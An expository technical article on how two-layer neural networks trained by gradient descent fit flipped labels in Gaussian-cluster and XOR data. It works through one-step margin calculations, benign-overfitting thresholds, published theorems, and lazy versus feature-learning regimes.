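# Learning Gaussian clusters from partly wrong labels: signal, memorised noise and benign overfitting in two-layer networks

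## The data, the network and the question

Supervised classification trains a model on labelled examples, and in large datasets some of those labels are wrong. A neural network with enough weights can reproduce the wrong labels along with the right ones. Theorists study how this happens, and when it does harm, in a simplified case where inputs are scattered around two centres in a high-dimensional space, a known fraction of the labels are flipped, and a network with one hidden layer is trained by gradient descent.

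The interest goes back to *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016), which replaced all the labels of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones. An Inception network fitted 100% of the training labels, whether they were true or random. It classified about 86% of the test images correctly after training on the true labels without regularisation, and about 10%, the rate of guessing, after training on the random ones. The training error on the random labels was close to zero, which counts against one classical explanation for good test performance, that a model can express only a limited range of functions. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) sets out, a limited range would have forced a high training error on those labels.

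However, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) found in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* that networks tend to learn simple shared patterns before they memorise. Their early predictions can therefore be more accurate than the labels. When Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) flipped 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, their network first predicted the true class of many mislabelled images and only later fitted the wrong labels.

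That order is common but not universal. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks on modular addition (adding whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number) and saw accuracy on the wrong labels rise slightly sooner than accuracy on the right ones. Among networks wide enough to fit all the training data, wider ones still generalised better. Final outcomes also vary. According to *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022), many networks used in practice end up with a test error that is near neither the optimum nor chance.

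### Two clusters with flipped labels

Chatterji and Long (2021), in *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime*, studied linear classifiers on a two-cluster data model, which Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2023), in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, then carried over to neural networks. In its Gaussian version, each of the n training examples arises as follows:

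1. A fair coin decides the true label ỹ_i, which is +1 or −1.
2. The input is x_i = ỹ_i μ + z_i. Here μ is a fixed vector of p numbers, and z_i consists of p independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
3. The observed label y_i equals ỹ_i with probability 1 − η and −ỹ_i with probability η.

The vector μ is the signal, which all examples in a cluster share up to its sign. The vector z_i is the individual noise, which is specific to example i. An example is clean if its observed label is the true one and noisy if its label was flipped. "Noise" therefore refers both to the individual noise in every input and to the wrong labels, which only a fraction η of the examples, the noise rate, have.

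Suppose p = 10,000 and ‖μ‖ = 10. The two centres, μ and −μ, are 20 apart, while a typical input is about 100 from its own centre. A classifier that used μ would still almost never be wrong, because the inner product of an input with μ is 100 times the true label plus a normal error with standard deviation 10. The difficulty is finding this direction in 10,000 dimensions from a limited number of examples, some of them wrongly labelled. The signal-to-noise ratio, SNR = ‖μ‖/√p, is 0.1 here.

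Step 3 flips labels independently of the input. Both papers allow more general noise, including an adversary who chooses which labels to corrupt, as long as the average corruption rate stays below a small constant. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) found that networks memorised human errors in CIFAR labels more easily than synthetic flips at the same noise level. The paper's explanation is that annotators make mistakes on misleading or ambiguous images, where the image itself suggests the wrong label. Independent flips leave this out, so results for the simple model transfer best to errors unrelated to the input.

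### The network and its gradient update

The network has p inputs, m hidden neurons and one output:

f(x; W) = Σ_j a_j φ(⟨w_j, x⟩), with j running from 1 to m.

Each neuron j takes the inner product of its weight vector w_j with the input, applies the activation function φ, and adds the result to the output f with weight a_j. The sign of f is the predicted label. The usual activation is the ReLU, φ(u) = max(0, u), which outputs zero for negative u. The leaky ReLU instead keeps a small positive slope for negative u. The difference matters for the proofs because under a leaky ReLU every example influences every neuron at every training step, while a ReLU neuron gets no gradient from an example on which its inner product is negative.

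Training changes only the first layer W, which consists of the w_j. Each output weight a_j starts at +1/√m or −1/√m at random and stays fixed. Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2023), in *Random Feature Amplification*, explain that this simplifies the analysis because the neurons fall into a positive and a negative group that never change. They believe that a proof with both layers trained is possible, but did not attempt one. Liu and Lu count the fixed layer as a departure from the way people normally train networks. The problem is still nonlinear with this layer fixed, because the trained weights are inside φ.

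Gradient descent minimises the average logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y_i f(x_i))), over the training set. The product y_i f(x_i) is the margin of example i, and a positive margin means that the network fits the example: its prediction agrees with the observed label, right or wrong. From small random starting weights, each step with step size α changes neuron j by

w_j(t+1) = w_j(t) + (α a_j / n) Σ_i g_i φ′(⟨w_j(t), x_i⟩) y_i x_i.

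The loss weight of example i is g_i = 1/(1 + exp(y_i f(x_i))), where y_i f(x_i) is the margin. The weight is about 0.05 at margin 3, 0.5 at margin 0 and about 0.95 at margin −3, so examples the network already fits well add little to the sum, while those it gets badly wrong count almost in full.

Under the data model, y_i x_i equals μ + y_i z_i for a clean example and −μ + y_i z_i for a noisy one. Clean examples from both clusters therefore contribute +μ to the sum, and noisy examples contribute −μ. Each example also contributes its own z_i, with the sign of the observed label, so everything that training adds to a neuron is a combination of μ and the n noise vectors. In this model, memorisation means fitting a label through z_i instead of through μ.

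### Signal and noise in separate patches

In the cluster model a neuron sees only the sum ỹ_i μ + z_i, and the two parts jointly decide whether it is active. Many theorists prefer a variant that keeps them apart. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks*, built inputs from two patches of equal size, one containing ỹ_i μ and the other z_i, in either order. The idea comes from photographs, in which only some patches bear on the class. Every neuron processes both patches with the same weights and adds the results, so its output is

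φ(⟨w_j, ỹ_i μ⟩) + φ(⟨w_j, z_i⟩).

The first term depends only on the signal and the second only on the individual noise. We can then write each weight vector as its starting value plus a multiple of μ and a multiple of each z_i, and follow those coefficients step by step. The coefficient on μ measures how far the neuron has learned the signal, and the coefficient on z_i how far it has memorised example i.

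Cao and colleagues had no flipped labels and made z_i exactly orthogonal to μ. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, added the flips and dropped the orthogonality. (Both papers use output weights of ±1/m, which changes the scale of f and hence of a suitable step size.)

The patch model also shows why training accuracy is a poor guide to test accuracy. With clean labels and more dimensions than examples, a classifier that reads only the signal patch can fit the whole training set, and so can one that reads only the noise patch. On new inputs, however, the noise classifier does no better than chance, while the signal classifier is correct. When some labels are flipped, a classifier that reads only the signal patch can no longer fit the training set, because a correctly labelled example and a mislabelled one from the same cluster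 have identical signal patches but opposite labels. A network that fits both must use their individual noise patches.

### More weights than examples

A network is overparameterised when it has more adjustable weights than training examples, which here means mp > n. Zhang and colleagues showed that some two-layer ReLU network with 2n + p weights can produce any labelling of n inputs in p dimensions. For n = 100 and p = 10,000, that is 10,200 weights, only 200 more than a single neuron has in this setting.

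Most of the theorems make the stronger assumption that p itself is much larger than n. Then even a linear classifier can fit any labels, because its outputs on n linearly independent inputs can be set separately. Frei and colleagues therefore place no condition on the width m. They left open whether a network can fit wrong labels harmlessly when mp > n but p < n, where the ability to set each output separately has to come from the hidden layer.

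### Why individual noise vectors barely overlap

In high dimension, independent noise vectors are also nearly orthogonal, and many of the proofs rely on this. If z and z′ are independent noise vectors with p = 10,000, the squared length of z is a sum of 10,000 squared normal draws, each with mean 1 and variance 2. The sum has mean 10,000 and standard deviation √20,000, about 141, so nearly every noise vector has a length close to 100. The inner product ⟨z, z′⟩ is a sum of 10,000 products, each with mean 0 and variance 1, so it is typically about 100 in size, positive or negative. Dividing it by the two lengths gives a cosine of about 0.01 in size, so the angle between the vectors is typically within roughly half a degree of a right angle.

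During training, a weight change along z_i therefore moves the output on example i a hundred times as much as it moves the output on any other single example. With n = 100, the other 99 inner products have random signs and add up to about 1,000 in magnitude, a tenth of the 10,000 from z_i's inner product with itself. A network can thus memorise one label while barely changing its other predictions.

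A proof has to allow for inner products whose signs do not cancel. If n inner products of size √p all had the same sign, they would total n√p, which is less than p only when p exceeds n². The signal also adds ‖μ‖² to the inner product of two inputs from the same cluster. Both effects appear in the condition that Frei and colleagues impose, which requires p to exceed a large constant times both n‖μ‖² and n² log(n/δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. With n = 100 and ‖μ‖ = 10, both n² and n‖μ‖² equal 10,000, so the example with p = 10,000 illustrates the geometry but does not meet the theorem's condition.

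Some results do not assume that the inputs are nearly orthogonal. *Random Feature Amplification* assumes tight clusters, in which each input's noise is shorter than the distance from the origin to a cluster centre, and the number of dimensions need only grow with the logarithm of n. Inputs from the same cluster then nearly coincide.

### Three questions and two error rates

There are three questions to ask about a noisy example: whether the network fits it early in training, whether the network fits it by the end, and, if so, whether predictions on new inputs suffer. Almost any combination of answers is possible.

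Frei and colleagues, in *Random Feature Amplification*, stop training after 1 + 1/(4α) steps, when the network fits every clean example and no noisy ones, so their theorem covers only the early question and not the other two. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, follow training further in a patch model. Their network first predicts the true labels of the noisy examples, then gets worse on test data as it fits the wrong ones. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data*, use four clusters that no linear classifier can separate. After one gradient step their network fits every training label but does no better than chance on new inputs. Some steps later its test error is close to zero, though it still fits every training label. The early stage of training is therefore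 not always the harmful one, and a paper in which the network does not fit flipped labels early on need not contradict one in which it fits them at once.

With two classes, a network that does not fit a noisy example's wrong label predicts its true label, but with ten classes it may predict a third label. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, therefore count the corrupted examples for which a network predicts the wrong training label separately from those for which it predicts the true label.

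The harm question needs a yardstick as well. Error against true labels is the probability that the prediction on a new input differs from ỹ; call it E. Error against observed labels is the probability that it differs from y, when the new label is itself subject to flipping. If flips are independent of the input, a prediction disagrees with the observed label either because it is wrong and the label is intact, or because it is right and the label is flipped:

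observed-label error = (1 − η)E + η(1 − E) = η + (1 − 2η)E.

A perfect classifier has an observed-label error of η, and a guessing one has an error of 1/2 on both true and observed labels. With η = 0.1, a true-label error of 2% becomes an observed-label error of 11.6%. Training cannot bring the observed-label error on new data below η, because fresh flips are unpredictable. Baygorrea and Gomes saw this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The dependence of predictions on the wrong labels, given the true class, grew on the training set but stayed near zero on held-out images with newly drawn wrong labels.

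*Benign Overfitting without Linearity* and Kou and colleagues report observed-label error, so the lowest possible error is about η. Xu and colleagues and Han and colleagues report true-label error, which can be about zero when the clusters are well separated. On the training set, the two measures can rank networks in opposite orders. A network that fits every observed label has an error of 0 against the observed labels and about η against the true ones, while a network that predicts every true label has an error of about η against the observed labels and 0 against the true ones.

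The test inputs can differ too. Han and colleagues build theirs by adding fresh noise to a noise vector from the training set, to imitate irrelevant features that recur in real data. The network can then reproduce a memorised label at test time. This would be much less likely with entirely new noise vectors.

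## The first gradient step: when a flipped label is fitted at once

A short calculation shows when a single training step already fits the flipped labels. It uses one linear unit, f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩, that starts from w = 0. The output on every example is then zero, so every loss weight is 1/2, and one step of gradient descent gives

w = (α/2n) Σ_i y_i x_i.

The factor α/2n changes the size of the outputs but not their signs, so we can leave it out. This leaves w = Σ_i y_i x_i, the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its observed label.

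### Margins on the training examples

Let S be the number of clean examples minus the number of noisy ones, which is about (1 − 2η)n. Each clean example adds μ to the sum and each noisy example subtracts it, so

w = Sμ + Σ_i y_i z_i.

The margin of training example k is the inner product of w with y_k x_k. For a clean example, y_k x_k equals μ + y_k z_k. Its inner product with Sμ is about S‖μ‖², and its inner product with the noise sum is about p, because that sum contains y_k z_k itself and the squared length of z_k is about p. The other terms have mean zero.

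For a noisy example, y_k x_k equals −μ + y_k z_k. The signal contribution therefore changes sign. The noise contribution does not, because the label enters it twice and y_k² = 1. The margins are then, up to the common factor,

clean: p + (1 − 2η)n‖μ‖²

noisy: p − (1 − 2η)n‖μ‖².

The term p comes from memorisation, because the copy of z_k in w raises the margin of example k whether its label is right or wrong. The other term comes from the signal and moves every prediction towards the true label. One step therefore fits a typical noisy example if p exceeds (1 − 2η)n‖μ‖², or equivalently if (1 − 2η)·n·SNR² < 1.

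### Scores on new inputs

For a new input x = ỹμ + z, w contains no copy of the noise z. The output times the true label, which is positive when the prediction is right, therefore averages (1 − 2η)n‖μ‖², without the term p. It varies between inputs because z overlaps by chance with both parts of w. The overlap with Sμ has a standard deviation of (1 − 2η)n‖μ‖, and the overlap with the n noise vectors has a standard deviation of about √(np). The error against true labels is then

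E ≈ Φ(−(1 − 2η)n‖μ‖² / √((1 − 2η)²n²‖μ‖² + np)),

where Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below u.

When p is small, the term np hardly matters and the error is close to Φ(−‖μ‖), the error of a classifier that uses the exact μ. The term np comes from estimating μ from noisy inputs. It becomes serious when √(np) reaches the average score, at p = (1 − 2η)²n‖μ‖⁴.

### Two thresholds and three outcomes

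Apart from factors that depend on η, there are thus two thresholds for p, namely n‖μ‖² and n‖μ‖⁴. If ‖μ‖ is well above 1, three outcomes are possible:

- If p is well below (1 − 2η)n‖μ‖², the step fits the clean examples and predicts the true labels of the noisy ones.
- If p is between n‖μ‖² and n‖μ‖⁴, and not close to either, the step fits every observed label, and most predictions on new inputs are right.
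- If p is far above n‖μ‖⁴, the step fits every observed label, and predictions on new inputs are close to chance.

The thresholds are a factor of ‖μ‖² apart, so the range in which fitting every label is harmless is wide only if the clusters are well separated. With p = 10,000, ‖μ‖² = 25 and η = 0.1, predictions on new inputs are poor when n is below about 16, and from about 500 examples upwards the first step starts to leave some flipped labels unfitted. More data makes a flipped label harder to fit because the signal adds up over examples, while each example's own noise enters w only once.

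*Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) uses the same sum Σ y_i x_i to explain the idea behind its theorems. It arrives at the same two conditions in orders of magnitude. The ratio p/n must be much larger than ‖μ‖², so that the signal does not prevent wrong labels from being fitted, and ‖μ‖² must be much larger than √(p/n), so that new inputs are classified correctly. The explicit margins and the error formula above are calculated from the model and are not a published theorem.

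### A worked example

With n = 100, η = 0.1, ‖μ‖² = 25 and exactly ten flipped labels, S = 80 and the signal term S‖μ‖² is 2,000. The thresholds n‖μ‖² and n‖μ‖⁴ are 2,500 and 62,500 respectively. Three values of p give the three outcomes. The margins are averages, and the errors are measured against the true labels.

| p | Clean margin | Noisy margin | Standard deviation of a margin | Test error | Test error if no labels were flipped |
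|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | +2,500 | −1,500 | about 460 | about 0.001% | about 0.0003% |
| 10,000 | +12,000 | +8,000 | about 1,100 | about 3% | about 1% |
| 1,000,000 | +1,002,000 | +998,000 | about 10,000 | about 42% | about 40% |

At p = 500 a noisy margin is more than three standard deviations below zero, so the step fits almost no flipped labels. At p = 10,000 it is about seven standard deviations above zero, and the step fits nearly all of them.

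The last column shows how much of the error comes from the wrong labels. At p = 1,000,000 the classifier would be nearly as bad without them, because 100 examples are too few to locate μ in so many dimensions. At p = 10,000 the flipped labels raise the error from about 1% to about 3%. "Harmless" therefore describes the limit, where the error goes to zero with or without flipped labels. At moderate sizes they can raise the error noticeably.

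A better method could not avoid the second threshold either. *Benign Overfitting without Linearity* cites a lower bound by Giraud and Verzelen for this Gaussian model with clean labels. Up to constants, no classifier trained on n examples can have an error smaller than exp(−min(‖μ‖², n‖μ‖⁴/p)).

The transitions are gradual. At p = 2,000, the average noisy margin is zero and one step fits about half of the flipped labels; at p = 4,000, it fits more than 99%. The test error rises more slowly, from about 0.04% at p = 2,000 to about 21% at p = 62,500. The earlier example with p = 10,000, n = 100 and ‖μ‖ = 10 is close to the lower threshold. With η = 0.1, its average noisy margin is 2,000 and the standard deviation is about 1,300, so one step would leave roughly 6% of the flipped labels unfitted.

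### Where the published theorems lie

The closest published result with all three outcomes is in *Training shallow ReLU networks on noisy data using hinge loss*, by George, Murray and colleagues (2023). The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − margin), so an example stops contributing to the gradient once its margin reaches 1. Their inputs all have length 1, and they vary the share of the squared length that belongs to the signal. In the notation used here, that share is close to ‖μ‖²/p when it is small.

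If the share ‖μ‖²/p is above roughly 1/n, George and colleagues' network fits the clean examples and never the noisy ones. If it is below roughly 1/√(np), the network fits every example and misclassifies at least an eighth of new inputs. These bounds correspond to p = n‖μ‖² and p = n‖μ‖⁴, the two thresholds from the one-step calculation, although the theorems describe the end of training. Between these thresholds, they prove harmless fitting only for shares above about 1/√p, up to a logarithm. For the rest of the range, they rely on earlier papers that used the logistic loss.

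Other papers use different units, which can hide how much their assumptions differ. Some fix ‖μ‖ = 1 and give the individual noise a variance of σ² per coordinate. Dividing all inputs by σ gives noise of variance 1 per coordinate and a centre with ‖μ‖² = 1/σ². The table below uses these rescaled units. C is a large constant that differs between papers, and the conditions on p omit logarithmic factors.

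| Paper | Data and network | Main assumptions, for noise of variance 1 | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | two clusters, linear classifier | ‖μ‖² a large constant; p/n between 1 − η and 1 | p below n‖μ‖² |
| Frei and colleagues, *Random Feature Amplification* | XOR clusters, ReLU | ‖μ‖² ≥ C²p; p and n at least logarithmically large | p far below n‖μ‖² |
| Han and colleagues | signal and noise patches, ReLU | n‖μ‖²/p of constant order; p ≥ Cn² | p near n‖μ‖² |
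| Frei and colleagues, *Benign Overfitting without Linearity* | two clusters, smoothed leaky ReLU | p ≥ Cn‖μ‖² and p ≥ Cn²; ‖μ‖² ≥ C log n | p above n‖μ‖²; low test error if p is well below n‖μ‖⁴ |
| Xu and colleagues | XOR clusters, ReLU | p ≥ Cn²‖μ‖²; ‖μ‖² ≥ Cn^0.51 √p | p between n‖μ‖² and n‖μ‖⁴ |
| Kou and colleagues | signal and noise patches, ReLU | p ≥ Cn‖μ‖² and p ≥ Cn²; ‖μ‖² ≥ C log n | p above n‖μ‖², on either side of n‖μ‖⁴ |
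| George and colleagues | two clusters, ReLU, hinge loss | p of order n² or more for the harmless case; few flipped labels | all three ranges |

The signal strengths in the table explain why early training fits no flipped labels in *Random Feature Amplification* but all of them in Xu and colleagues' paper. Both papers train a ReLU network on XOR clusters, but the first requires ‖μ‖² to be larger than p, and the second requires it to be smaller than p/n². Xu and colleagues also attribute the difference to the stronger signal in *Random Feature Amplification*.

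The linear model of Liu and colleagues is also on the strong-signal side, because n‖μ‖²/p is at least 1/σ², which is 100 for σ = 0.1. This is less obvious because the noise vectors have length σ√p in the paper's units, which makes each cluster much wider than the distance between the two centres. Liu and colleagues prove that early in training the classifier's accuracy on the mislabelled examples, measured against the true labels, rises from about 50% to more than 99.99%.

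The proofs assume p ≥ Cn² to cover the case where all the overlaps have the same sign. The one-step calculation requires only that p be much larger than n, because there the overlaps add up to about √(np).

### The patch model at the threshold

The patch model gives the same comparison, at least when the initial weights are tiny. At initialization, a neuron is active on the signal patches of only one cluster, so only about n/2 examples move it along μ. The network predicts a class through the neurons whose output weight has that class's sign, and after the step all of them respond to that class's signal patch. Only about half of the neurons with the sign of an example's observed label respond to its noise patch, because the others were inactive on it at initialization. Each side of the comparison is therefore halved, so the comparison is again between p and (1 − 2η)n‖μ‖².

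Han and colleagues assume in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* that n·SNR² is of constant order. They prove that at the end of the first stage, when the network predicts the true label of every noisy example, every neuron's coefficient on the signal is larger than its coefficient on the noise of any example. By the one-step calculation, this requires the constant to be large enough. If the constant were 0.1, the first step would already fit the flipped labels. Their two-stage result therefore applies to data on the strong-signal side of the threshold, but close to it.

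### Starting weights that are not small

The calculation starts from zero weights. A network of this kind cannot start there, because neurons of the same sign with identical weights would stay identical. Real training starts from random weights, which already produce random outputs, so the first step decides the predictions only if it changes the outputs by more than their initial size.

For a wide ReLU network, Xu and colleagues show that the output after one step is approximately (α/8n)⟨Σ_i y_i x_i, x⟩ when the starting weights are small enough. In the example with p = 10,000, this gives a noisy training example a margin of about 10α, and a new input a score of about 2.5α for its true label. If each starting weight has standard deviation ω, the initial output has a standard deviation of about ω√(p/2), or 71ω in this example. The step size α must therefore be well above 7ω to fit the flipped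 labels, and well above 28ω to determine predictions on new inputs.

The theorems require a much larger α. *Benign Overfitting without Linearity* requires α to be at least ω√(mp), which is 100√m·ω for this p. For the same n, p and ‖μ‖, the threshold in Xu and colleagues' condition is 40,000·m^1.5·ω, although this example does not meet their other assumptions.

If the starting weights are larger than that, one step leaves many predictions as random as before, so the calculation gives the direction of the change but not the resulting classifier. When Xu and colleagues simulated training with a step size that was small relative to the starting weights, the network still fitted the training labels first and generalised afterwards, but both happened later. Much larger starting weights can also keep the neurons close to their initial directions throughout training, which prevents feature learning.

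The size of the initial outputs matters, not the size of the weights. Liu and colleagues start from a weight vector of length 2, while their cluster centres have length 1. But the initial outputs are only about 2σ, because a random vector in high dimension is nearly orthogonal to the centres and the noise is small in every direction.

### Unequal loss weights

Once the loss weights differ, the coefficient of μ in the update is proportional to the total loss weight of the clean examples minus that of the noisy ones, and no longer to S. With 90 clean and 10 noisy examples, the signal contribution is zero when the average noisy example has nine times the loss weight of the average clean one. At higher ratios, training moves the classifier away from the signal.

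Frei, Vardi and colleagues turn this into a condition on the noise rate η. Suppose that w is a weighted sum of the y_i x_i in which no weight is more than τ times another. In the worst case, every noisy example has τ times the weight of every clean one, and the signal keeps its correct sign only if 1 − η > τη, or equivalently η < 1/(1 + τ). Nearly half of the labels can be wrong if the weights are equal, but fewer than 20% if τ = 4.

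How much the loss weights differ between examples depends on the regime. When the inputs are nearly orthogonal, an example's margin depends mostly on its own updates, so an example with a larger loss weight gains margin faster, which then reduces its loss weight. Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett use this in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity* to prove that the ratio between any two loss weights stays below a fixed constant throughout training.

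When the signal is strong, it raises the margins of all clean examples together and lowers those of the noisy ones, so each example no longer determines its own margin. Liu and colleagues prove that during early learning the average squared loss weight falls for clean examples and rises for noisy ones, each by at least about 5% of its starting value. Flipped labels that are not fitted at the first step can therefore still be fitted later, and in this model training with the logistic loss eventually fits them.

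With the hinge loss, an example that has reached a margin of 1 has zero weight, so the ratio between two weights can be infinite. George and colleagues therefore could not bound this ratio, and instead counted how many updates each neuron receives from clean and from noisy examples. When the signal is strong, the noisy examples end up activating no neuron. The network's output on them is then exactly zero and they contribute no gradient, so training can end without fitting them.

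### Units that are not linear

After one step, the weight vector of a ReLU neuron is a sum over only the examples that activated it, roughly half of the training set and a different half for each neuron. The linear result reappears when many neurons are added up. Each example activates about half of the neurons, so all examples make the same average contribution. Since φ(u) − φ(−u) = u for the ReLU, two neurons with output weights of opposite sign together act like a linear unit. A very narrow network averages poorly, and a particular noisy example may activate few or no neurons that can help to fit it.

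The averaging removes most of the signal for XOR clusters. The centres μ₁ and −μ₁ have the same label, so their contributions to Σ y_i x_i nearly cancel, as do those of μ₂ and −μ₂. The term p is unaffected. This cancellation is why Xu and colleagues' network is still at chance on new inputs after one step, even though p is below n‖μ‖⁴. The criterion for fitting a flipped label at once still holds in this case, but the criterion for test accuracy does not.

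For strong-signal XOR clusters, the linear approximation does not capture how individual neurons behave. In *Random Feature Amplification*, a neuron that happens to start slightly closer to μ₁ than to −μ₁ receives more of its updates from the cluster at μ₁, so the contributions from the two clusters do not cancel within that neuron. The step can then align single neurons with cluster centres, even though the sum over all neurons would show no sign of learning.

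Activations that are flat at zero are a more serious exception. Cao and colleagues' first patch-model paper used a ReLU raised to a power greater than 2. Its slope φ′ is close to zero when the starting weights are small, and is larger for patches that already overlap more with a neuron. Examples therefore contribute unequally to the first update, and small initial differences grow over many steps. The thresholds derived here do not apply to that network.

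### More than one step

Several small steps add up to the same sum Σ y_i x_i as long as all outputs stay well below 1, because the loss weights then remain close to 1/2. For the linear unit with p = 10,000, the clean margins reach 1 when the number of steps times α is about 0.017. Xu and colleagues require α to be at most 1/(Cnp), which is less than one millionth for n = 100 and p = 10,000, so the linear unit would need more than 16,000 steps. Their theorem covers only the first √n steps, ten in this case, and requires the ratio of loss weights to stay close to 1 throughout.

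The first step predicts later behaviour well when the data form two clusters and the inputs are nearly orthogonal, but how well it does so in general depends on the data. Frei, Vardi and colleagues studied the classifier to which training on the logistic loss converges, in the limit of very small steps. For a linear model, this is the maximum-margin classifier, the shortest w that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. They show that this classifier is also a weighted sum of the y_i x_i, with weights that become equal as the inputs become orthogonal and equal in length. The classifiers after one step and after very long training are then nearly the same, up to scale.

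For a leaky ReLU network, the final decision boundary is provably also that of a linear classifier, but the weights can differ more. The bound on their ratio approaches 1/s², where s is the slope for negative inputs. The theorem therefore allows a noise rate of up to 49% for the linear classifier and up to 0.49·s² for the network, or about 12% when s = 0.5.

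## How neurons come to point along the cluster centres

The one-step calculation treats the sum of all the neurons as a single linear unit. It predicts which labels the network fits, but not what any one neuron learns. That limitation hardly matters for two clusters, where a linear rule is good enough, but it does matter for XOR clusters, because no linear rule works and different neurons have to respond to different clusters.

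### Feature learning and lazy training

A network can fit its training data almost without changing its neurons. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call this lazy training. They compare the network with its linearisation, which replaces f by its tangent at the starting weights W₀:

f̄(x; W) = f(x; W₀) + ⟨∇f(x; W₀), W − W₀⟩.

The network and its linearisation around the initial weights always behave alike at the beginning of training. Training is lazy if they stay close until it stops. They stay close when the loss falls a lot while the gradient ∇f barely changes.

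For the two-layer ReLU network, the gradient of f with respect to neuron j is a_j φ′(⟨w_j, x⟩) x. The factor φ′ is 1 if the neuron is active on x and 0 if it is not, so the gradient at x changes only when neurons switch on or off for that input. The inner product of the gradients at two inputs is the neural tangent kernel, which here equals

K(x, x′) = ⟨x, x′⟩ × (share of neurons active on both x and x′).

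The kernel measures how much a small training step on one example changes the network's output on another. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) gives the usual definition of feature learning in deep learning theory, which is that this kernel changes during training. In lazy training the kernel stays nearly fixed, and the network amounts to a linear classifier on random features that do not improve during training.

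Whether training can turn a neuron depends largely on the starting weights. Suppose the centres have length 1 and the individual noise is shorter. A neuron starts with a length of about ω√p, where ω is the standard deviation of each starting weight, and t steps can move it by at most about 1.4·αt/√m. If ω√p is much larger than this, the neuron cannot turn, and if it is much smaller, training can set the neuron's direction almost from scratch. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) reports that the same three quantities, the starting scale, the learning rate and the width, decide between the two regimes in very wide networks.

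Lazy training can reduce accuracy. Chizat and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks on 100-dimensional data whose labels came from a network with three neurons. The test error rose with the size of the starting weights until it levelled off at the error of the linearised network.

### Why two clusters are a weak test

With two clusters at μ and −μ, the best classifier is the sign of ⟨μ, x⟩. A lazy network, whose neurons barely change direction during training, can also learn this rule, so good test accuracy on two clusters is not evidence that the neurons have turned toward the cluster centres.

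Neurons turn towards the cluster centres if the starting weights are small, but this is not always an advantage. In *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026) analysed training both layers of a network on two Gaussian clusters with correct labels. The neurons first turn towards the average training input of one class, while the loss hardly falls, and then grow in roughly that direction. Smaller starting weights align them more closely with the average. But the average of a finite sample differs from the true centre, so aligning too closely with it can reduce test accuracy.

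Yeom and colleagues found a similar optimum in image classifiers. For one network trained on CIFAR-100, a moderate increase in the strength of feature learning raised the best test accuracy from 53.6% to 59.8%, and a further increase lowered it. Their theory does not extend to strong-signal data with flipped labels, because it assumes that any two training inputs have a positive inner product after each is multiplied by its label. A clean and a noisy example from the same tight cluster violate this assumption.

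XOR clusters are a harder test. Their centres are μ₁, −μ₁, μ₂ and −μ₂, where μ₁ and μ₂ have equal length and are at right angles. Inputs near μ₁ and −μ₁ have the true label +1, and inputs near μ₂ and −μ₂ have the true label −1. The name comes from the logical function "exclusive or", because an input's true label depends on whether its components along μ₁ + μ₂ and μ₁ − μ₂ have the same sign or opposite signs.

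A linear classifier gives x and −x opposite predictions. In this distribution x and −x are equally likely and have the same true label, so the classifier is wrong on one of them, and its error is 50% whatever its direction. Four ReLU neurons are enough to solve the problem, one for each centre:

φ(⟨μ₁, x⟩) + φ(−⟨μ₁, x⟩) − φ(⟨μ₂, x⟩) − φ(−⟨μ₂, x⟩) = |⟨μ₁, x⟩| − |⟨μ₂, x⟩|.

In *Classifying high-dimensional Gaussian mixtures*, Refinetti, Goldt and colleagues (2021) measured how much feature learning helps on these data. They kept the distance between the centres fixed relative to the noise in each coordinate as p grew. A network with four trained neurons came close to the lowest possible error with a number of examples proportional to p, while lazy methods needed about p² examples just to beat guessing.

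### One large step

Frei and colleagues show in *Random Feature Amplification* how randomly initialised neurons come to point along the four centres, even when some labels are wrong. In their paper, the centres have length 1 and the individual noise has standard deviation σ in each coordinate, so the SNR is 1/(σ√p).

A random neuron is nearly perpendicular to every centre. The cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√p in size, but almost never exactly zero. Among the positive neurons (a_j > 0), about half lean very slightly towards μ₁ and the rest towards −μ₁. The negative neurons split in the same way between μ₂ and −μ₂.

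This slight lean determines which examples activate a neuron. With p = 10,000 and σ = 1/300, the SNR is 3. If a positive neuron is scaled to length 1 and its cosine with μ₁ is 0.005, its inner product with an input from the cluster at μ₁ is 0.005 plus an error with standard deviation 0.0033. This product is positive for 93% of that cluster, but for only 7% of the cluster at −μ₁. Both clusters have the label +1, so the first pulls the neuron towards μ₁ and the second towards −μ₁. The pulls would cancel if the neuron were equally active on both clusters, but here the first pull is 13 times as strong.

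Let N_c be the sum of the observed labels over the examples in cluster c that activate the neuron. The starting weights are tiny, so all outputs are close to zero and all loss weights close to 1/2. Apart from a small remainder, the first step changes the neuron by

(α a_j / 2n) · [(N_{μ₁} − N_{−μ₁}) μ₁ + (N_{μ₂} − N_{−μ₂}) μ₂].

The remainder comes mainly from the individual noise, and the strong signal keeps it small.

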